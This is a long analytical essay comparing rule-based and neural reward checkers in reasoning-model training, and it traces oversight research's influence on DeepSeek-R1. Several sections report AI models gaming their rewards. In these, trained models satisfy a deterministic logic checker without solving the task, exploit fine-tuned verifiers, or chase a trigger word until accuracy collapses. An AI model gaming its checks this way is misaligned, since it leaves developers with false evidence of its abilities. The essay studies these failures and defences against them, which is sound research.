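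DeepSeek preferred rules wherever they would work because they are hard to manipulate. To make its reward model more reliable, it used training data with the reasoning behind each score as well as the score.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem in *VTOOL-R1* when they trained a model to answer questions about charts and tables. The answers were too varied for an exact comparison, so they used a small language model to check whether each one matched the key. They call this a "pseudo rule-based reward", which is a fair description of its role, though an odd name for a neural network's output.

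*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an answer key helps language models judge responses. The models judged 2,000 responses, half of them right, with and without the reference answer. Qwen3-32B judged 95.8% correctly with it and 78.9% without it. Eleven of the twelve models did worse without the key, by between 5.6 and 19 points, and the exception was a very weak model that did no better than guessing either way. A 1.7-billion-parameter model with the key scored 81.1%, slightly above the 80.2% of a 235-billion-parameter model without it, so at least on these problems, the key made up for a more than hundredfold difference in size.

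### VeriFree's hidden answer key

VeriFree, the method in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, is the opposite case, because its name denies that it has a verifier although its reward depends on a reference answer. One line of algebra shows why that reward, the model's probability of writing the reference answer, equals the average reward from exact matching. Write x for the problem, z for the reasoning, y for the model's answer and y* for the reference answer. If an exact match earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the expected reward for the reasoning is

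Σ P(y | x, z) · [y = y*] = P(y* | x, z)

where the sum runs over all possible answers and the bracket is 1 when the two are equal. All the terms except one vanish.

VeriFree and an answer matcher give different rewards when a correct answer has several forms. If the key is 8/5, for example, the model might, after some reasoning, write 8/5 with probability 0.3 and 1.6 with probability 0.5. A good answer matcher accepts both, for an average reward of 0.8, but VeriFree gives 0.3, as exact string matching would on average. The developers used only reference answers of fewer than seven tokens, which probably limited the problem, and found that one form of each answer was enough for training. On MMLU-Pro, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for one they trained with a learned verifier.

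VeriFree's reward also depends on the reasoning, unlike a matcher's. If the working ends with "a total of 7 apples" and the answer key has 6, the model is unlikely to write 6 next, so the reasoning gets a low reward. But VeriFree would still reward bad reasoning that happened to lead to 6, just as a matcher would.

### Where the line helps and where it misleads

The distinction between programs and networks helps explain DeepSeek's choices, since DeepSeek avoided neural rewards because of reward hacking and the extra resources they require. It also shows which checkers needed research on training verifiers. Answer matchers did not, because people could write them without collecting judgements of solutions.

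Whether a checker is a neural network is a poor guide to whether it counts as oversight, because what it compares a response with matters more for work without an answer key. A network that decides whether 1.6 means the same as 8/5 does a clerical job, and it would be strange to say it supervises a stronger system. A proof checker is a fixed program, yet it can confirm a proof that no person has been able to find. A critic who restricts the charge to networks would include the network that matches answers and exclude the proof checker.

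If critics instead limited the charge to methods that need no answer key, it would apply to proof checkers, tests that need no stored results, and Lightman and colleagues' process reward model, which judges each step without a key and which the team presented as alignment research. It would not apply to R1-Zero's mathematics training, VeriFree, or DeepSeek-V3's network when it only matches answers.

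## Whether learned and programmatic checkers fail differently

DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of R1's reasoning training because it had seen models exploit them. If models can generally exploit neural checkers but not programs, that is a practical reason to treat the two kinds separately, whatever they are called. Researchers have since measured the errors of both kinds and trained models against each. Models have often exploited networks that write out their judgements, but they have also exploited some programs and failed to exploit some networks.

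### Two error rates and one index

A checker's *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong responses that it accepts, and its *false-negative rate* is the share of right responses that it rejects. Statisticians combine the two in Youden's index:

J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)

A perfect checker has a J of 1. One that accepts responses at random has a J of 0, and one that accepts wrong responses more often than right ones has a negative J.

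A checker's errors are random if its chance of a mistake depends only on whether the response is right. With such a checker, a right response earns an average reward of 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong one earns the false-positive rate. The difference between these averages is J, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from every reward, so only this difference affects which responses become more likely. Random errors therefore scale the learning signal by J.

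Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model checkers in this way. Gupta and Joshi give the error rates from that work for two checkers on MATH-500:

| | Rule checker | Language-model verifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 33.6% |
| False-negative rate | 10.4% | 16.2% |
| Average reward for a right response | 0.896 | 0.838 |
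| Average reward for a wrong response | 0 | 0.336 |
| J | 0.896 | 0.502 |

The rule checker keeps about 90% of the signal and the language model about half. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which the checker's errors change too, so the average advantages of right and wrong responses differ by J/σ. When three in eight responses are right, as in the earlier example, this difference is 2.07 with a perfect checker, 1.90 with the rule checker and 1.01 with the language model.

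### Do random errors only slow learning?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens over a whole training run. If p is the probability of a wrong response and η is the learning rate, they find that p changes at the rate

−η · (J/σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

Everything here except J is positive, so wrong responses die out if J is above 0 and take over if it is below 0. As long as J is positive, the checker's errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. Rad and colleagues tested this by flipping verdicts at random while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

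In the same experiments, however, false positives did more harm than false negatives. According to Gupta and Joshi, a J of 0.3 gave a final score of 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, against 20.8 with a clean reward. The formula offers a possible reason. Suppose one response in five is right. If the checker rejects 70% of right responses and makes no other mistakes, the gap J/σ is about 1.26. If it instead accepts 70% of wrong responses, J is still 0.3 but the gap is only 0.70, because undeserved rewards make the scores noisier. Once most responses are right, false negatives shrink the gap more, so false positives do the most harm on hard problems.

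Whether checker errors only slow learning or also lower the final accuracy ("rate, not fate") also depends on how one trains. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that with a KL penalty, random errors do both. The penalty keeps pulling the model back towards its starting point, and errors weaken the reward signal that counteracts it. With 30% false positives and 40% false negatives, their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 24.9% on MATH instead of 52.2%, while a 3-billion-parameter Llama model lost only 0.2 points. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that in a direct test with two small Qwen models, sampling more responses per problem did not close the gap that the errors had opened.

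J is even less useful for comparing real checkers. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of two learned reward models on school-level mathematics. The first had 2.0% false positives and 39.2% false negatives, for a J of 0.588, and the second had 21.6% and 32.4%, for a J of 0.46. Both language models they trained did worse with the first reward model, although its higher J implied that they would do better. One reached 52.5% with the first and 64.0% with the second. This may be partly because the error rates were measured on wrong answers made by changing the numbers in right ones, not on mistakes that a model had made. J also treats errors as random, whereas a real checker tends to make the same mistake whenever it sees the same kind of response.

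### More accurate verifiers, worse training

Huang and colleagues provide the best direct comparison of programmatic and learned checkers, because they measured each checker on a fixed set of responses and then used it as the reward in training. The fixed set contained 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o labelled the responses, and its labels agreed closely with the judgements of two people on a sample of 1,000.

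*Precision* is the share of accepted responses that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct responses that the checker accepts, or 1 minus the false-negative rate. On the responses of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, three widely used rule-based checkers all had precision of about 0.99 or more. The simplest, which mostly compares strings, had an average recall of 0.86, and the other two averaged 0.92 and 0.93. On science questions, where answers take more varied forms, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58.

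Recall was also lower for stronger models, which solve harder problems and so give more complicated answers that the rules fail to recognize. This is a drawback in a training signal, because the checker rejects more of the model's correct answers as the model improves.

Learned verifiers did better on the fixed set. The best one, a 1.5-billion-parameter network that other researchers had trained to compare answers, had a recall of 0.96 to 0.98 on the mathematics datasets and a precision of at least 0.98.

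For training, Huang and colleagues used their hybrid verifier, in which a network reviews what the rules reject. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, starting from the base model, and also fine-tuned a verifier of their own. Fine-tuning raised that verifier's recall on the rejected responses from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. The table gives the best score from each run, with a dash where they report no run:

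| Reward during training | Six mathematics tests, after training on DeepScaleR | The same tests, after training on Skywork-OR1 | GPQA Diamond, after training on science questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules, then an ordinary 1.5B model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules, then the most accurate verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
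| Rules, then their fine-tuned verifier | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The ordinary model and the most accurate verifier beat rules alone in all four of their runs. The margin was widest on science questions, where the rules rejected the most correct answers. The verifier that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned was more accurate on the fixed set than the ordinary model it came from, but it worked poorly as a reward. It finished 0.6 points ahead of rules alone in one run and well behind in the other two.

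The best scores also don't show how these runs ended. At each checkpoint, the researchers had GPT-4o judge a sample of responses independently of the reward. In the DeepScaleR run with the fine-tuned verifier, the reward jumped after about 450 iterations while GPT-4o judged the responses to be getting worse, and accuracy eventually collapsed. The model had found responses that the verifier accepted even though they didn't answer the question. In the science run, the same thing happened after about 200 steps, and the trained model's best score was below its score before training.

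These figures measure the failure that *DeepSeek-R1* described but did not quantify. Huang and colleagues also tested a range of networks on 13 kinds of deliberately misleading answer. One kind fooled the weakest network 77.9% of the time. Larger networks were usually, but not always, harder to fool.

The exceptions were two *discriminative* verifiers, networks that give a verdict without writing out any reasoning. On the six kinds of misleading answer in the main results, neither was wrong more than 1.1% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest that verifiers that reason in writing are easier to mislead because the answer can influence that reasoning. They then used the larger discriminative verifier in a training run, again applying it after the rules. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts throughout, and the trained model scored 21.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 15.3%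 for training on rules alone.

That result comes from one run with one 7-billion-parameter model, and a verifier can do well in training only because the model being trained is too weak to find its faults. Huang and colleagues suspect this happened with the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, which did well in training but badly against the misleading answers. The discriminative verifier passed both tests, so a weak model is a less likely explanation for its success. If it also holds up with stronger models, the problem that DeepSeek found would apply to some network designs but not all.

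### Programs that models learned to satisfy

Answer matchers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, and they can do so very often. In *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), Gupta and Joshi audited four checkers without human judges. They rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms, so every rejection was certainly an error. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, depending on their configuration. One configuration also consistently accepted a certain kind of wrong number, so even answer matchers have false positives that a model could learn to exploit.

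*TinyV* found that 38.5% of about 226,000 responses rejected by a rule-based checker during ordinary use were right. This is the share of rejections that were mistaken, not the false-negative rate, which also depends on how many right responses the checker accepted. Having a small network review the rejections raised the trained model's average score from 51.8 to 54.5.

Unit tests err in the other direction, by accepting wrong programs. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, the original tests for a set of basic programming problems accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger suite rejected, although only about half of the disputed programs turned out to be wrong. In 28.5% of a sample of realistic software repair tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) looks for such defects before training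 by feeding the checker many generated responses to find wrong ones that pass, much as security engineers test other software.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) gives the clearest case of models exploiting a program. Models had to infer the logical rule behind a set of labelled examples. The checker was deterministic and contained no neural network, but it tested only whether the output gave the right labels for those examples. Models trained with RLVR learned to satisfy it without finding a rule. According to Gupta and Joshi, one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In a controlled training run, the reward and the true score began to diverge at about step 250, and by step 500 they were 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale.

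Training against another, stricter checking program removed the shortcut. This program checked whether the output still worked on a logically equivalent version of the task, a test that only a real rule passes. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which had not been trained on checked answers, didn't use the shortcut, while reasoning models such as GPT-5 did, so that training probably taught it.

Not every false positive leads to this. Gupta and Joshi report that the programming tests that accepted incorrect programs inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but the trained model's accuracy on new problems was within 0.2 points of what stricter tests produced. The model apparently had no easy way to produce more of the incorrect programs that the tests accepted.

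### Random and exploitable errors

The logic checker differs from the programming tests in whether the model can learn to trigger the error. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* with long sums of decimal numbers, for which a program can always compute the right answer. They started with a perfect checker and added one fault at a time. A *random* error was equally likely for all right responses or for all wrong ones. A *systematic* error depended on some property of the response, such as its layout or a word in it, so the model could learn to trigger or avoid it.

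The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems after up to 500 training steps:

| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers in one common layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
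| Accepts anything with a certain polite opening | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with a certain word typical of code | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When a random half of the wrong answers earned full marks, Qwen3-1.7B lost about 3 points. With the faulty check for a word typical of code, it ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%, far below its score before training.

Systematic rejections did little lasting damage because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English, so Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then rose almost as usual. Rejections would do more harm if they covered a whole subject, because the model could not avoid them and would have nothing to learn from.

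The two words had such different effects because the model used them in different kinds of responses. The polite opening mostly preceded ordinary working, so the model could add it and still solve the problem, though it had little reason to improve. The word typical of code preceded imitation programs that the model couldn't run, followed by made-up results. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that responses with the trigger would have received from a perfect checker. Triggers that were common before training and had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Those with a positive one led to a plateau, and rare triggers with a negative one tended to disappear.

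An invented example shows why J does not predict a collapse. Suppose 20 of 100 responses are right. Fifteen contain the trigger, and only one of those is right. The checker accepts all 15, along with the 19 right responses that lack the trigger. It has no false negatives and accepts 14 of the 80 wrong responses, so its false-positive rate is 17.5% and its J is 0.825, much better than the language-model verifier's 0.502 on MATH-500. But responses with the trigger receive an average reward of 1, while the others average 19/85, or about 0.22. Training therefore favours the trigger, and accuracy falls towards 1 in 15, the rate among responses that contain it.

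J can't be negative here, because a checker with no false negatives has a J of 1 minus its false-positive rate. The theory for random errors would therefore predict slower learning, or none, but never a collapse. In another of the experiments, Egashira and colleagues narrowed the range of nearly correct answers that the checker accepted, so that it covered only one side of the truth. The initial error rate fell, but the trained models did worse because they learned to overestimate or underestimate from the one-sided error.

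The same fault can also be harmless when training a different model. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 never wrote the word typical of code, so the checker never rewarded it for doing so. Error rates from a fixed test set can't reveal this, because they don't measure which responses a particular model is likely to produce.

These experiments used a simple task and faults that the researchers planted. Real checkers have many faults at once, and most are harder to trigger than one that responds to a single word. But the results fit the natural cases well, including the logic checker and Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier. Egashira and colleagues' faulty checker was also an ordinary program, though they modelled the single-word fault on a weakness of language-model judges.

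### What a rising reward can hide

Error rates can also change during training. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the share of wrong responses a partial check accepts rises as the model learns to satisfy it. A rate measured before training may therefore be too low.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* when this drift does more harm than good. Suppose the checker accepts 50% of responses at one point in training and 60% later. If the share of wrong responses among the accepted ones grows from 10% to 40%, the share of all responses that are both accepted and right falls from 45% to 36%, even though the reward has risen by 10 percentage points. In general, the reward rises while correctness falls whenever the loss from the shift towards wrong responses exceeds the gain from higher acceptance.

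They also prove that nobody can detect this from the training record alone. Two cases can have the same model, problems and checker but differ in whether all the accepted responses are right. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so the records look the same, however detailed they are. Telling the cases apart takes outside information, such as a person's audit of a sample of the accepted responses. In Moya and colleagues' experiment with a language model, a correction based on such audits reversed a decline in correctness.

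The proof assumes that the checker never rejects a right response, but it does not depend on how the checker works. The wrong responses that a test suite accepts are as hidden from the developer as those that a neural network accepts.

### Does the type of checker predict the type of error?

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker mostly accepts or mostly rejects in error depends on what it checks and who built it, not on its family. Their main examples fall on both sides of the line between programs and networks:

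| Checker | Kind | Evidence | Main error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based answer matcher | Program | 0% false positives, 10.4% false negatives | Rejecting |
| Standard programming tests | Program | Accept 15.3% of programs that a larger suite rejects | Accepting |
| Logic checker | Program | Models took the shortcut on up to 74% of hard tasks | Accepting |
| Repaired tests written by a language model | Program | Defective 61.9% of the time | Rejecting |
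| Language-model verifier | Network | 33.6% false positives, 16.2% false negatives | Accepting |
| Mathematics reward model | Network | 2.0% false positives, 39.2% false negatives | Rejecting |

The first half of their conclusion seems right for programmatic checkers, and the reason is simple. An answer that matches the key is almost always correct, so an answer matcher's mistakes are mostly rejections of correct answers written in another form. A correct program will pass a few tests, but so will many incorrect ones, so a test suite's mistakes are mostly acceptances of incorrect programs. The logic checker likewise tested a condition that every real rule meets but that many other outputs also meet.

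The claim about who built the checker has less support, because it depends heavily on tests that a language model wrote for a single audit. The mathematics reward model's error rates are also weaker evidence than they appear, since the wrong answers it judged were artificial and perhaps unusually easy to reject.

"Not on its family" is also slightly too strong. The fairest comparison holds the task fixed, as with the two checkers on MATH-500, where the program accepted no wrong answers and the network accepted a third of them. Gupta and Joshi themselves consider DeepSeek's choice of rule-based rewards sound. But people often draw a broader conclusion from this evidence than it supports. For short answers with a key, a program is usually safer than a language model that writes out its judgement. That advantage doesn't carry over to programs that check something else, and discriminative networks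 may not share the language model's weakness.

### Consequences for the charge

The answer matching in R1-Zero's mathematics training is fairly hard for models to exploit. In its programming tasks, though, test suites can reward wrong programs, just as learned checkers can reward wrong answers. A defender of oversight research therefore has only a partial case for treating programmatic checkers as a separate subject on the grounds that models can't exploit them. The answer-key argument is a better defense because it applies whether or not the checker is a program.

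The results also affect how much capability a critic can attribute to learned verifiers on the narrow reading. In Huang and colleagues' runs on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems with known answers, rules alone raised the average score by 14 points, and adding a network raised it by at most another 2.3. The network's share of the gain was larger on science questions, where rules alone added 5 points and the best network added another 3.6, as one would expect if networks become more valuable when answers are harder to match. This gives some support to the critics' worry about later systems, provided that the networks can withstand long training.

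Researchers are now trying to make both programmatic and learned checkers harder to cheat. Auditing accepted responses, attacking a checker before training and closing the loopholes that models find are useful for test suites and learned judges alike. This work is close to what oversight researchers do, since it aims to stop a capable system from satisfying its supervisor without doing the task. A critic who applies the capabilities charge only to networks would overlook that a test suite that is harder to cheat also gives developers a better reward for training more capable models.

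## What oversight research contributed to training on checked answers

A critic who blames oversight research for R1 has to show that this research supplied DeepSeek's checks or brought training against such checks into use. Published papers are an imperfect record of influence, since researchers also pick up ideas in conversation and don't cite everything they read. But papers usually state the problem they address and the work they build on, and for outcome rewards, both mostly lie outside oversight research.

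### Unit tests and answer keys as rewards

By 2018, researchers had already used reinforcement learning to train models that wrote programs in special-purpose languages. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, extended the approach to Python. They worked at Salesforce, and their complaint was a practical one. Developers trained code models to predict the next token of a known solution, which doesn't directly teach a model to write programs that work. They also made no use in training of the unit tests that came with many programming problems. Le and colleagues turned the results of those tests into a reward:

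| What happens to the program | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| It doesn't compile | −1.0 |
| It crashes | −0.6 |
| It runs but fails a test | −0.3 |
| It passes every test | +1.0 |

They then subtracted the reward for the program that the model writes when it always picks the most probable token. If that program crashes and another attempt runs but fails a test, the other attempt scores −0.3 − (−0.6) = +0.3. Training reinforces that attempt, even though it is wrong, because it did better than the program that crashed. GRPO later made a similar comparison, using the average reward of a group of attempts instead of a single program's reward.

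CodeRL had a learned verifier too, a small network called the critic. The critic learned from the test results to predict which of the four outcomes a program would have, and its predictions determined how much weight each token received in training. On APPS, a set of programming problems, the model solved 2.00% of the test problems at the first attempt before reinforcement learning, 1.62% after reinforcement learning with equal weights, and 2.20% with the critic's weights. The differences are small, but the test results helped only in combination with the critic. CodeRL was already combining a learned verifier with a programmatic checker in 2022, and the project had nothing to do with oversight. Le and colleagues drew on reinforcement learning for translation and image captioning. They mention alignment only in their closing discussion, where they suggest that training on a user's tests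 also brings a model closer to what the user wants.

The use of answer keys has a similar history. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, wanted models to reason in writing before answering, but didn't want to pay people to write thousands of examples. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Show the model a few worked examples and have it write reasoning and an answer for every training question.
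2. Keep the responses whose answers match the key.
3. For each question the model got wrong, reveal the answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. Keep that reasoning if it arrives at the answer.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, then start again with the new model.

Zelikman and colleagues point out that training a model only on its responses that reach the right answer approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. With their method, a 6-billion-parameter model improved from 36.6% to 72.5% on a test of common sense, and from 3.1% to 10.7% on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. They say the method was inspired by expert iteration, a 2017 technique in which a fast learner repeatedly imitates a slower expert. They also noted the method's main weakness, that a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning,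 and left open how to filter out such reasoning.

The critics have a slightly better case when it comes to datasets. GSM8K came from Cobbe and colleagues' work on verifiers, and Zelikman and colleagues used its problems but not the verifier. But if supplying problems with known answers makes someone responsible for what others train on them, the critics bear more of that responsibility, since Hendrycks and others published both MATH, whose problems DeepSeek used in its early work on reinforcement learning, and APPS, whose unit tests provided the reward for CodeRL. It seems more sensible to say that anyone who publishes a good test with an answer key makes this kind of training easier, whatever the test was for.

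### A safety study that tested answer matching

The study by Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind is harder to dismiss, because it was explicitly motivated by safety and used answer matching as a reward. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author, had helped propose debate as a safety method.

Oversight researchers were interested in mistakes that survive an easy check. A teacher can reject solutions with wrong answers by checking only the answers, but has to read the reasoning to find faults in a solution with the right answer. The researchers also worried about *tampering*, in which a system earns a good score by interfering with whatever produces the score. An assistant rewarded for user satisfaction might, for example, steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead approve each action by itself, the assistant gains nothing from changing users' preferences later.

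The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model and the GSM8K problems. Some versions of the model started from five worked examples in the prompt. Others started with fine-tuning on the human-written solutions, which Uesato and colleagues counted as process supervision because the model learns every step. Most versions were then trained further by expert iteration. In one variant, essentially the method from *STaR*, an answer matcher selected the solutions to learn from, while the others used an outcome or process reward model. People labeled the steps of 1,560 solutions up to the first major mistake, and the process reward model learned from the resulting 9,856 labels.

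Each version generated 96 solutions to every test problem, then selected one by majority vote or with a reward model. The *final-answer error rate* is the share of problems with a wrong answer. The *trace error rate* is, among solutions with right answers, the share with at least one wrong step. People judged 200 such solutions for each of the ten versions with a reported trace error rate.

| Starting point | Further training rewarded by | Final choice made by | Trace error | Final-answer error |
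| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five examples | – | Majority vote | – | 41.5% |
| Five examples | Answer matching | Majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Human solutions | Answer matching | Majority vote | 12.1% | 20.2% |
| Human solutions | – | Majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Five examples | – | Outcome reward model | – | 27.8% |
| Five examples | Answer matching | Outcome reward model | 12.4% | 16.6% |
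| Human solutions | Answer matching | Outcome reward model | 3.7% | 14.2% |
| Human solutions | – | Outcome reward model | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Human solutions | – | Process reward model | 3.5% | 14.1% |
| Five examples | Outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | Process reward model | 3.8% | 12.9% |

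Training by answer matching produced nearly the same final-answer error rate as training to imitate human solutions (23.5% against 22.3%, with majority voting). People had to write much less for it, since an answer takes one to four tokens and a full solution takes hundreds.

The reasoning was worse in the version trained by answer matching. That version started from five examples and used an outcome reward model for the final choice. It gets about 83 of 100 problems right, but about 10 of those 83 solutions contain a wrong step. The version that only imitated human solutions and chose with a process reward model gets about 86 right, and about 3 of those 86 solutions contain a wrong step. One solution from the answer-matching version correctly gives 12 as the number of face masks used in two days, but also states that "there are 2 days in a day".

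Uesato and colleagues found that models rewarded directly for final answers had a high trace error, 12.4% at best, if they had never trained on human solutions to these problems. The paper extends this conclusion to every version rewarded directly for final answers, but its table shows an exception. The version that learned from human solutions before answer matching had a trace error of 3.7% when a reward model made the final choice. The trace figures are also noisy. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 22.8% if one rater was enough.

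The outcome reward models were trained only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer, but their predictions unexpectedly agreed more often with people's labels for the steps (85%) than with the outcome labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a network than working out the answer. This would explain why training against the reward model worked better than training against the answers it had learned from. For the versions that started from five examples, switching from the answers to the reward model lowered final-answer error from 16.6% to 13.8% and trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%.

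### A baseline or a contribution?

Uesato and colleagues used answer matching as a baseline to see what process supervision adds. They credit the method to *STaR*, which had appeared eight months earlier. Their version had an error rate of 23.5% on GSM8K, compared with *STaR*'s 89%, but they attribute the improvement to a better base model.

The study measured how much a model needed human solutions to become good at mathematics, and found that training on answers alone worked almost as well. Before then, a developer could reasonably have thought that human solutions were necessary. The paper recommended outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, a description that also fits the problems DeepSeek later chose for R1. A developer who cared only about final answers could have read the paper as justification to stop collecting written solutions.

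But a developer who copied the paper's best results would have used a learned verifier as the reward, since learned verifiers beat answer matching in every comparison of final-answer error. DeepSeek, however, found that they weren't worth the resources they required. Both findings may be right, because Uesato and colleagues trained for only five rounds, which gave the model much less time to find a verifier's faults than R1-Zero's 10,400 steps would have. The paper probably added a little to the evidence for outcome rewards, but to call it a cause of R1, a critic would have to show that it changed what some developer did.

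### GRPO began with learned verifiers

The best link between verifier research and R1 is *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper. Eleven months before R1's release, it introduced GRPO, whose first version used rewards from trained networks.

The networks' training data came from answer checks, as it did for Cobbe and colleagues' verifier. DeepSeek built the data by following Math-Shepherd, a paper on step-by-step verifiers. Ren and colleagues had cited that paper to show what people now meant by "scalable oversight", so by the critics' own classification, GRPO was developed alongside a product of oversight research.

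With a process reward model, GRPO can give each step of a response a different advantage. It normalizes the scores of all the steps in the group, then sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and every later one. If a response has three steps with normalized scores of 0.5, −1.0 and 0.8, the tokens in the first step get an advantage of 0.3, those in the second −0.2 and those in the third 0.8. The second step's low score therefore lowers the first step's advantage as well as its own.

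In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning on about 144,000 questions, with 64 responses to each, raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K. In tests on a smaller model, GRPO did better with step scores than with a single score for the whole solution, and both versions beat a simpler method that fine-tuned the model on responses with correct answers. GRPO's advantage over the simpler method may not come from its learned verifiers, because the two methods differed in two ways. The simpler method judged answers with a program instead of a learned verifier, and, unlike GRPO, it never trained the model away from wrong responses. *DeepSeekMath* reports no run of GRPO with answer matching as the reward, the combination DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

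How much R1 owes to this work depends on whether its training algorithm, GRPO, needed learned verifiers. DeepSeek's main reason for GRPO was that it drops PPO's second network, which reduces the resources needed for training with any kind of reward. DeepSeek also argued that scoring responses relative to one another suits learned verifiers, because reward models usually learn from comparisons between responses to the same question. That may have helped suggest the idea, but it can't have been essential, because CodeRL had already subtracted one program's reward from another's.

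DeepSeek was reading oversight research. *DeepSeekMath* notes that about 20% of the labels in Lightman and colleagues' dataset were wrong, and proposes looking for algorithms that tolerate unreliable rewards. It cites OpenAI's work on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, and predicts that such methods "will bring a fundamental change to the learning algorithms". A capabilities team was planning to use safety research to train better models, which is almost exactly what the critics feared. But these were plans, and for R1's reasoning DeepSeek avoided unreliable rewards by choosing questions whose answers a program could check.

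### OpenAI's mathematics team

Work on verifiers and work on safety overlapped most at OpenAI. Cobbe and colleagues presented their verifier in 2021 as a way to make models more accurate at school mathematics, while Lightman and colleagues presented theirs in 2023 as an alignment method that also raised accuracy. Karl Cobbe, Vineet Kosaraju and John Schulman worked on both papers, and Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment research, joined them on the second.

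The research therefore served both safety and capabilities, and dividing it between them would be artificial. In the published record, OpenAI's interest in verifiers for mathematics predates the alignment argument, so the team seems to have had sufficient reason to work on them without a safety motive. The most distinctive part of the later project was its large set of human step labels. If concern for safety explains the expense of those labels, then the safety motive added the part of the work that DeepSeek left out of R1.

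It isn't clear from the public record what OpenAI did with this research. OpenAI has said it trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, but it doesn't seem to have published where the reward came from, which problems the model practised on, or whether it used a process reward model. Lambert's description of o1 as an early success of RLVR is an outsider's judgement.

OpenAI hasn't released enough information to establish whether it trained o1 with step-by-step verifiers or rewarded it only for right answers, and the difference matters for the charge. If OpenAI used the verifiers, o1 would be a much better example for the narrow reading than R1. Oversight research might then also bear some responsibility for R1, since competitors learned from o1's release that a model could learn to reason at length. If OpenAI rewarded only right answers, the earlier research may still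 have given the team experience and data, but its verifiers would have been as unnecessary as they were for DeepSeek.

### When a program can't recognize the answer

The narrow reading should do better on tasks that programs can't grade. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) studied an intermediate case, in which an answer key exists but a program often can't determine whether a response matches it.

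Researchers, most of them at Meta, point out that most training problems have numbers or multiple-choice options as answers because those are easy to grade, whereas scientists often need to derive an equation, a matrix or a function defined in pieces. They therefore produced the Principia Collection, 248,748 graduate-level problems in mathematics and physics with answers of this kind. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote the problems and attempted each one eight times. An answer became the key if at least five attempts agreed on it.

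Such answers are difficult for Math-Verify, the program for comparing mathematical expressions. It can reject a correct formula because it uses m where the answer key has n, or has its terms in a different order. The researchers collected 168 cases in which Math-Verify disagreed with o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, and asked human reviewers which was right. The reviewers sided with o3 94% of the time. Because the sample included only disputed cases, this figure is weak evidence of how often Math-Verify is wrong in general.

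Aggarwal and colleagues then trained the same 4-billion-parameter model six times, combining three checkers with two sets of problems. One set was DeepScaleR, whose answers are mostly numbers or simple expressions. The table shows the average score across eight tests, which include number and multiple-choice questions as well as the harder kind of answer:

| Checker | Agreement with people on the disputed cases | Score after training on DeepScaleR | Score after training on Principia |
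| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | – | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Math-Verify (program) | 6.0% | 28.7 | 16.3 |
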